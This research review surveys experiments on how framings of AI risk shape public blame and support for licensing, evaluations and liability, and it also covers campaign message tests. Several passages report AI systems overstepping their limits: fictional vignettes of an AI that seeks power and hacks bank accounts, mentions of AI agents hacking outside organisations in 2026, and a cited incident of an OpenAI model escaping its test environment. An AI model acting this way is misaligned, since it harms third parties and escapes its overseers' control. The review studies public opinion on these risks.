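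To show that two articles work equally well, a researcher has to decide in advance which gaps are too small to matter, such as those under 3 points, and then show that the margin of error fits inside that range. With 300 people in each group, the margin is about 7 points either way, which is too wide. It would take more than 1,600 people per group, even if the measured gap were exactly zero. Hoes and Gilardi's last experiment had groups of about 1,200, which would have been big enough to detect a gap of 5 points if they had asked participants about policies.

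### From worry to policy

People who worry about AI tend to want stricter rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two made-up proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for the other two features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

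This kind of choice also avoids the ceiling effect. But everyone in this experiment read the same balanced account of risks and benefits before choosing, not a warning, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign how risky people thought AI was. The link between worry and policy preferences is therefore only a correlation. Two experiments on less dramatic dangers did assign warnings at random.

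Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave short texts about AI's effect on the environment to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. A negative text described the electricity that AI uses and the carbon emitted in training it, and a positive text described how AI can save energy in buildings. Each text attributed its information to a scientist for half of its readers and to a journalist for the other half. A control group read nothing.

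The texts changed beliefs about AI's effect on the environment a great deal, but changed support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies much less. On a scale from −100 to +100, the control group rated AI's environmental effect at 8.5, slightly positive. The negative text lowered this score by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for regulation was about 42 in the control group, on a scale of the same length, and the negative text raised it by only 5.4 points. This rise was significant on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only and which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction in advance. On the more common two-sided test, it would have narrowly missed the 5% threshold. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not significant even on the one-sided test. Whether a scientist or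 a journalist delivered the news made little difference.

A large change in belief therefore produced a small change in policy support, even though the regulation concerned the harm that the text described. Yet the positive text, which was about saving energy in buildings, raised support for one policy, a government subsidy for heating and cooling systems that use AI, by 15 points. As Brodeur and colleagues point out, the positive text and the subsidy dealt with the same technology, while the negative text was about AI in general. If they are right, people apply what they have just read to the policy it most resembles. That would be a kind of steering, though it depends on the subject of the text and involves no culprit.

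The largest of these experiments concerned jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A random group of 3,304 read nothing before answering. Everyone else first read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

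Among people who read no statement, 64% thought that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could also choose any measures they supported from a list of nine. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies (stronger regulation or breaking up monopolies). Support for only a few measures depended on which statement people read. Readers of the pessimistic statement were more likely to support taxing robots than readers of the optimistic one, and the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for tax credits for innovation.

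If a cheerful speech about AI raises support for regulating technology companies as much as a gloomy one, the result is hard to explain with any theory of framing. Perhaps simply reading about AI made people want the government to do more about it, as reading about crime made people favour enforcement in the 2014 metaphor studies. The speeches also ended with policy promises, so a rise in support for taxing robots could come from the grim forecast or from the promise to protect workers.

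Battiston and colleagues also tested mobilisation, which few others have done. Participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions, or none, and follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it. Almost 43% said that they intended to sign, but only about 3% of the sample did, which suggests that stated intentions can be a poor guide to action. The optimistic statement lowered the share willing to sign any petition by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement increased support for government action but had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

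A couple of months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences between the groups on intervention or on any policy. Events in between included Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. The second survey was also small. If the four groups shrank evenly, each had about 750 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 7 points from the control group. The original effect of the pessimistic statement was 6.7 points. The survey is reasonable evidence that the effect faded, but it could easily have missed a remaining effect of a few points.

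### Asking the same people twice

Some researchers have used no control group. They ask people a question, show them a warning and ask again. This costs little and needs few participants, because each person's first answer is compared with their second. But participants can easily guess how the researchers hope their answers will change, and some will change them to match.

The earliest work on extinction warnings was a set of ten surveys of 50 people each, published in 2023 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, American and Dutch participants watched or read a media item, such as a video of Elon Musk warning about AI or an explanatory article from the news site Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.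 Before and after, they also listed the events they thought most likely to wipe out humanity. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of them moved AI up the list or added it. The group also reported wide support for government involvement in regulating AI among people whose awareness had risen, but the surveys had no control group, so it is unclear how much of that support already existed.

The Observatory has kept asking that open question, which is a stricter test of awareness than a rating scale because it does not mention AI. People count as aware only if they name AI, robots, computers or something similar among the three causes of extinction they think most likely. In 2023, more than nine in ten did not. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) surveyed 300 people, with a margin of error of about 5 points either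 way. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the latest figure ten points higher and cautiously suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of stories about rogue AI may explain the rise. If so, control groups have changed too. Most people in a 2023 control group had never connected AI with extinction, but many in today's control groups have already encountered the warning in the news, so an experiment now measures the effect of one more warning.

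In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts and asked them how their views had changed. One text reported that experts were worried, and another explained how a machine might pursue its goals too literally. A third compared humans dealing with a superintelligent system to a child trying to run a business, and the last told a story of humans gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are high for about three minutes of reading, and the answer options probably inflated them, because people could choose between three degrees of "more" but only one of "less". In addition, a fifth of the sample were Wilson's friends and family.

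All four of Wilson's texts were broadly about losing control of AI, so they show how results might vary within a single frame. The story shifted readers furthest towards regulation, by an average of 2.04 points on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.56 to 1.60 for the others. With 25 people reading each text, that difference could easily be due to chance, but a larger experiment could test it.

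An event at Harvard in March 2026 used the same method with a longer and more persuasive warning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average rose less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer.

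The size of the shift depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, though two people are weak evidence. The pattern also fits the simpler idea that a warning mostly affects people who have not heard it before.

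The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. That left little room for an increase, and agreement rose to 96%. The surveys included no questions about policy. The main question included the assumption that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded, so the answers apply to a world without the rules that a pause or a licence would bring.

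### Menacing pictures and human-sounding words

None of these warnings portray AI as malevolent. Two other experiments come a little closer to doing so, but neither gives much reason to think that this framing is especially persuasive.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people in a nationally representative survey different texts and pictures about AI. One text presented AI as social progress and the other as a Pandora's box, releasing evils that nobody can put back. People who read the progress text were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. The comparison can't establish whether the progress text raised support or the Pandora's box text lowered it. The pictures, which included virtual assistants, personal robots and menacing AIs from films, made no difference. The survey took place before ChatGPT, when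 few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, but it is the most direct test here of whether a frightening machine is enough to change minds.

Describing software as if it were a person had similarly little effect in a recent experiment. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and surveyed them before and after they read seven or eight pages of neutral articles. Some versions described how language models "think", while others gave the same information by describing the models' mechanisms. Among the 718 people who read these articles, the human-like wording did not noticeably change views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control or whether safety testing works. The experiment did not test language that portrays AI as malevolent.

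Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group of 97 people excerpts from published articles about catastrophic dangers, which they called the "Doomsday" condition. They wanted to check that a single reading session could shift opinions, and Palm and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that texts about risk could do so. After reading the excerpts, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. For confidence in testing, the data fit a real change about 37 times better than no change.

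A frightening text may persuade readers that safety tests are useless, which is a problem for anybody hoping that alarm will build support for evaluations. But the participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the questions. Hou and colleagues also asked about the effectiveness of testing, not about support for making it compulsory, and somebody who doubts that tests work may still want the law to require them.

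The researchers also asked people, before and after reading, to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for harm in short fictional cases. After the "Doomsday" articles, the evidence favoured little or no change in how people ranked users and developers, and it was too weak to tell whether they blamed the AI system more. The researchers had kept the articles' original wording rather than rewriting them to accuse anyone in particular.

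## Experiments on malice, accident, misuse and blame

Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments in which they describe a harm involving AI to participants and vary who or what caused it. The results show how people divide blame between a criminal, a careless company and a machine, which responses to general warnings about AI cannot show. Most of the experiments measure only blame, a few also cover fines or compensation, and none measures support for licensing, compulsory evaluations or a pause in AI development.

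### One bank theft, several culprits

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing the four frames against each other. British and American participants on Prolific read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. About 160 participants each read one of three versions, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the user and the AI.

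| What happens in the story | Nearest frame | Blame on user | Blame on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | Misuse | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks | Loss of control | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power, reasons that money would help, and hacks banks | Loss of control, with a hint of malevolence | 49 | 73 |

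Taking the criminal instruction out of the story lowered blame on the user by 37 points and raised blame on the AI by 26. Both changes are much larger than any that warnings have produced in support for a policy. Giving the AI ambitions of its own changed almost nothing. With about 55 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so a modest effect is still possible. But these figures don't support campaigners' hopes that a scheming machine will provoke more outrage than a disobedient one. The AI in the story did not hate anyone, so the full malevolence frame remains untested. Whether people want to punish a machine they blame is also unclear, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) lists this as a question for future research.

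Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When the AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25. An AI that made the same choice had been rated 74. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person carried it out, participants still blamed the person more, by 87 to 57. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an instruction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly argues that people may hold humans responsible in workplaces because the AI's role leaves it little freedom.

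Another experiment, with 159 people, added the AI's developer to the stories. In the version with the criminal user, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with the innocent user, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. They thought the criminal user deserved more blame than the developer but was less able to foresee the harm. The user's ratings were lower than in the earlier stories, which had no developer, and the AI's were nearly the same.

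Despite this result, a criminal may still draw blame away from a careless company, as the second piece of hot metal did in Cushman's welding story. Only the developer in the criminal's version knew about the danger, and that knowledge may have increased its blame by about as much as the criminal reduced it. Separating the two effects would take four versions, pairing each kind of user with each kind of developer.

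If ignoring a test is as blameworthy as skipping it, a law that only requires companies to run tests addresses one of the two things people object to. They might want someone to have the power to block a release after a bad result, which is closer to licensing, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask about this.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026, which makes their story closer to frontier AI than most. But the story is about a theft from some bank accounts, which has identifiable victims and a limited cost, and people may reason differently about a disaster that has neither.

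### When jurors may not blame the machine

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that people would otherwise put on it. They gave 199 American mock jurors two of four cases each: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The researchers treated all four as unintentional wrongs, so the experiment mainly concerns the accident frame, although the kidnapping case involves a scam.

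Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, which is the company that offers the system to users. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript now divided the blame differently from one another.

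| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. Juror B scaled the humans' shares up proportionally to total 100%. Juror C cut the deployer's share and raised the victim's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the deployer would owe $55,000 under juror A's split and $30,000 under juror C's.

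In 73% of the answers that had given the AI some fault, at least part of its share ended up with the user or the victim. Most of these answers scaled the shares as juror B did. On a stricter count, which treats scaling as neutral, blame shifted towards the user or the victim in 27% of the answers. A shift towards the victim can have severe consequences under contributory negligence, an American legal doctrine that denies all compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault.

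Some jurors treated the AI almost like an employee who had done wrong. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the business data and gave no separate blame to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it. Yet jurors who saw the AI systems in their own lives as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases (the correlations were about 0.1 and could easily be zero).

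The researchers also taught some jurors legal rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays, but this rarely changed a verdict. They therefore suggest a narrow reform that would let a victim collect the full amount owed from any party that used or deployed generative AI without reasonable care, even if that party was only partly at fault.

These jurors applied liability law but were not asked whether they wanted more of it. The cases also concern the deployer, which may not be the company that built the underlying model. Nguyen and colleagues expect those two companies to settle the cost between themselves by contract, so their results are little guide to how a jury would treat a frontier developer whose model caused harm through another company's product.

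### Does human-like language let companies off?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies might escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", and calls for more controlled research. Studies of language give this worry some support. In one experiment, people read either that a woman reaching for a napkin "toppled the candle" or that "the candle toppled", and the first group held her more liable for the cost. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes this experiment and applies the same idea to a chatbot.

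In one experiment, 122 students at the University of South Carolina learned about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, the chatbot "made an error". In the other, the company designed the chatbot, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. Average ratings of responsibility were nearly the same in both versions. On a scale from 1 to 100, the company's responsibility was rated 72 when the chatbot was described as the actor and 69 when it was described as a tool, while the AI's was rated 50 and 49.

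Petersen and Almor nonetheless report that wording which made the chatbot the actor reduced the responsibility people assigned to the company. In their statistical model, the effect of the wording depends on a person's experience with AI, so this reduction applies at a particular level of experience and not to the average reader. They also report that the wording increased blame on the AI among students who knew little about AI. They had more reason to expect this second finding, since inexperienced people have less knowledge to weigh against the description. Neither finding shows that the wording shifted blame overall.

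Describing an AI in more strongly human terms makes people blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told some participants about an AI with a name, a height, a dog and a taste for hiking, and told others about a plain program that did the same thing. The stories concerned wrongs such as putting high-status people first in the queue for Covid vaccines. Among 163 participants, the AI with a personality got more blame, 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4 for the plain program. Blame on the company also rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, but the change was not significant.

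In another of Joo's experiments, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Describing the AI as a guitar-playing character called Tony raised its share from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both differences were significant only on one-sided tests. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, more blame for the AI meant less for someone else, whereas on separate scales people can be angrier with everyone.

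Voters deciding whether companies should be liable are more like participants rating blame on separate scales than participants dividing it into shares, which is closer to how a court divides damages. Joo's finding on separate scales, where companies were not blamed any less, is therefore the better guide to public support for liability.

Hou and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question and got a similar result, with human-like wording barely affecting whom people held responsible. Participants ranked the AI, the user and the developer without ties, so the AI could rise only if one of the others fell. Some people read about recommendation systems, such as software that suggests films, and others read about language models. For both technologies, the evidence favoured no change in the developer's ranking. Some of the harms in the fictional cases were small, such as a chatbot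 giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant.

Human-like language can even increase blame on the people who build the technology. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI that made pictures as either an artist's tool or an artist itself. The pictures either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. When the AI was described as an artist, participants gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They divided the fine or prize money in the same way. The human artist was in the position of a user, so the experiment suggests that blame could move from users towards developers as AI systems seem more independent. This is one of the few experiments in which people decided who should pay, though art is very different from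 catastrophic risk.

Results on how much people blame users of AI are less consistent. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that people who hand a task to an artificial agent may be treated more leniently when it goes wrong than people who hand it to a human. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, participants judged a blogger whose post was full of harmful disinformation. Whether the blogger had used an AI model, and what kind, affected how much British participants blamed the blogger, but made no significant difference in the United States or Singapore.

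The effects may be small partly because people already have firm opinions about whether a machine can be blamed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that an attempt to make an AI seem more autonomous did not change how autonomous participants thought it was. Their prior attitudes about blaming machines were the most important factor in whether they blamed the AI.

In these studies, participants put most of the blame on humans. Even in the version with Tony the guitar player, the AI received a tenth of it. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. None of these studies measured support for a liability law such as the SAFE AI Act, but they give little reason to expect that calling AI an "agent" would undermine one.

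### Rival countries as culprits

The misuse frame includes hostile states, and people who blame the same state can support opposite policies. Someone who fears China's AI might want China and the United States both to slow down, or might want the United States to go faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that American politicians often want to go faster and use the race as an argument for light regulation.

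The best-known experiment is old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans, all of whom read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. One group read nothing else. Each of the others read one short news article:

- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior national security official.
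- A second article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked a worse arms race. They also said whether they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The survey did not ask about regulating companies.

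Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed respondents' answers. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but doesn't explain what the figure is a percentage of. The article did not significantly raise support for cooperation, and the nationalist article had little effect on either answer. The article quoting Hawking gave the same warning as Musk's but had no clear effect, so the difference might come from the speaker, the appeal to common humanity or chance.

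Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who agreed with cooperation, 29% also agreed with more military investment, and the two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Readers of the Musk article were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives (correlation −0.12). Zhang and Dafoe's survey therefore suggests that a warning about an arms race has to state the trade-off explicitly, because people don't infer it themselves.

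In the 2019 survey, 10% of Americans thought American AI research was the best in the world, and 7% thought Chinese research was. Americans are now three times as likely to say that China is ahead as to say that the United States is, although many are unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A control group today would already have the rivalry in mind.

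Searches found no full-scale randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 on competition with China and support for regulation. The nearest substitutes have conflicting results. America's New Majority Project asked Americans about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. There was apparently no control group, so the result raises the same doubts as other before-and-after surveys. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. That question asked people to weigh safety against competition with China.

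*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military uses, which surprised the researchers. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that people who see AI as risky will favor restraint.

### The experiment nobody has run

Searches found no experiment that tests how all four frames affect support for licensing, evaluations and liability. Carro and Lagnado varied the cause of a harm but measured only judgements such as blame. Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between regulatory proposals but did not vary the cause of any harm. A study could combine the two designs. Four groups would each read about a bank theft with a different cause, either a criminal, an untested product, a system that ignored its instructions or a machine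 that wanted to hurt people, and then give their views on each policy. A fifth group would read about the theft with no explanation.

The number of participants needed depends on how researchers ask about the policies. Suppose that half of people initially support each policy, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a frame that raises support for one policy by 8 points more than for another. If each participant answers about only one policy, the standard error of that 8-point difference is 1/√n, where n is the number of people for each combination of text and policy. The standard error must be at most 8 ÷ 2.8 = 2.9 points, so n is about 1,225. Five texts and four policies make 20 combinations, or 24,500 people.

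Asking everyone about all four policies requires far fewer people, because researchers can then compare each person's answers with one another. If those answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error becomes √(0.5/n), and about 610 people per text are enough. The whole experiment would need around 3,100 people, fewer than the 4,800 whom Hoes and Gilardi recruited for a single study. However, some people will try to make their answers consistent, which could hide steering. Asking about the policies in random order would let researchers check for this, since it doesn't affect each person's first answer.

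Even a clear result might not carry over to the largest dangers. Victims of a bank theft can sue, and a company can usually pay them. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue, or the damages may be more than any company is worth. People who want liability for a faulty chatbot might therefore prefer licensing for a system that could kill millions, whoever is to blame. Researchers could test this by having half of each group read about a much larger disaster with the same cause, which would double the number of participants they need.

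## Message tests run by campaign groups

Campaign groups also test messages about AI, to learn what to put in a leaflet, speech or advertisement so that people act. This is a more practical question than whether blame steers people towards one policy. The Campaign for AI Safety was comparing different wordings of its warnings as early as 2023. Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because far more people have since heard the warning.

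Campaign groups that tested messages in 2025 and 2026 mainly used three methods. They made people choose between messages, had focus groups rate a script second by second, or randomly assigned messages and then offered people a real petition. These tests mostly measure how persuasive a message seems or whether it gets people to act, and provide little evidence about support for licensing, evaluations, liability or a pause.

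### Picking the best and the worst

In maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), each question shows a handful of messages, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. After many such questions, each with a different handful, researchers can rank the whole list. If they instead asked people to rate 18 messages from 1 to 10, many would give almost everything an 8.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message that people saw 3,500 times, picked as best 1,100 times and picked as worst 700 times would score (1,100 − 700) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.11. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

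The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, used this method on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so a given message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. The team wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

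| Theme | Overall result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Strongest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Strong, with the least variation between messages | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | In the middle | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Weak | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Weak | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Weakest | No group strongly, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth |

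Most demographic groups ranked existential risk last or second to last among the themes. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the weakest theme in every group overstates the results.

A ranking also can't show how well any message works. Every question produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and one theme would have come first even if every message had been dull. Everyone in the test read messages, with no control group for comparison, so the results can't show whether the existential messages made people more or less willing to act, or by how much.

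Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a short story about someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality did very badly. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Surveying more people would only measure the effects of the same three messages more precisely. Researchers would need to test many more messages to find out whether extinction is a weak subject or whether Seismic wrote three weak messages about it.

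The six themes also differ from the four frames. "Jobs" and "children" identify who gets hurt, and a message about lost jobs could blame an employer, a technology company or nobody. The test comes closest to comparing frames when it sets weapons of mass destruction, which mostly suggest misuse, against existential risk, which mostly suggests loss of control. The weapons messages scored higher, but Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised those scores.

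Finally, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, as the unsigned petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment showed. Seismic's own focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why extinction came last

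Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and that no experiment has shown that the explanations apply to AI.

Mortality avoidance is one possible explanation for why extinction messages did worse. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention and then lose it. But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill enormous numbers of people, did better. Some of the children theme's power also comes from death, since focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers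 who died by suicide after using chatbots. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own death but not about other people's, which would be consistent with the theory. Seismic's test cannot separate these two reactions.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A chessboard with one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on would need about nine billion billion grains on the last square. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could speed up in the same way, and people who can't picture that will find warnings about the next few years absurd. This might explain why some readers dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why a one-line message failed. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that the bias affects highly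 educated people who know about it, so it doesn't explain why many AI researchers fear extinction when most of the public doesn't.

The self-reference effect is the most plausible of the three. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and almost everybody has had a job or been a lonely teenager, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But the original finding is about memory, and remembering a message is very different from contacting a politician. People without children also ranked the children theme second, so a message apparently doesn't have to be about the person reading it.

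A simpler explanation is that people don't believe the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which both experts and the general public thought an AI catastrophe unlikely. According to Witte's theory of fear, people will also turn away from a threat they do believe in if nobody offers a convincing remedy. A researcher could compare these explanations by testing three versions of the same extinction message, one with a real example added, one with a remedy added, and one with any mention of death removed.

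### What a dial can measure

Dial tests come from advertising and election campaigns. As participants watch or listen to a script, they turn a dial or move an on-screen slider up when they approve and down when they don't. A computer records each position every second and plots a line for each group, so researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered approval among conservatives or liberals. A moderator then asks participants why they reacted as they did.

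Dial testing is good for finding which words work and why, but bad for measuring how many people nationwide would react the same way, because the groups are small and researchers choose who is in them. Participants hear one long script instead of being randomly assigned to different ones, so the test can't show what they would have thought without it. It's also hard to know whether someone who turns the dial up agrees with the sentence or just likes the speaker.

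Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of these groups, held in late July and in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The most successful script began with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It went on to an emerging problem, then to future catastrophes, and ended by asking for six policies:

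- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Only the first, which would require evaluations, is one of the four policies that matter most here. Engagious did not report reactions to the other three (licensing, liability and a pause).

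In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. This is encouraging for advocates, but it suggests that frightening people can't raise support much, because support is already high among those who aren't afraid (the ceiling effect again). The groups were too few and too small to prove that fear makes no difference, though, and participants didn't have to choose between the policies or give anything up for them.

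Engagious found it harder to make participants afraid of AI. Its first script argued that people should worry because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident had a sizable persuasive effect because it made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem real.

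A real incident may well persuade people better than the word of a company leader, which fits the idea that disbelief is the main obstacle to warnings of extinction. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious gives no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was or how much of it came from the incident.

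The script also combined nearly every frame. It warned of people using AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and of AI threatening humans "all-by-itself", and it criticized frontier companies for not taking safety seriously. Combining frames may be sensible in a speech, but it makes it impossible to tell which accusation produced the effect.

The discussions afterwards are more informative about particular policies. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific rules too, but some doubted the remedy, in Witte's terms, because they expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men worried that if the United States restrained itself, China would not. Most of them supported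 a binding international agreement, whereas many American politicians use the same worry to argue for going faster.

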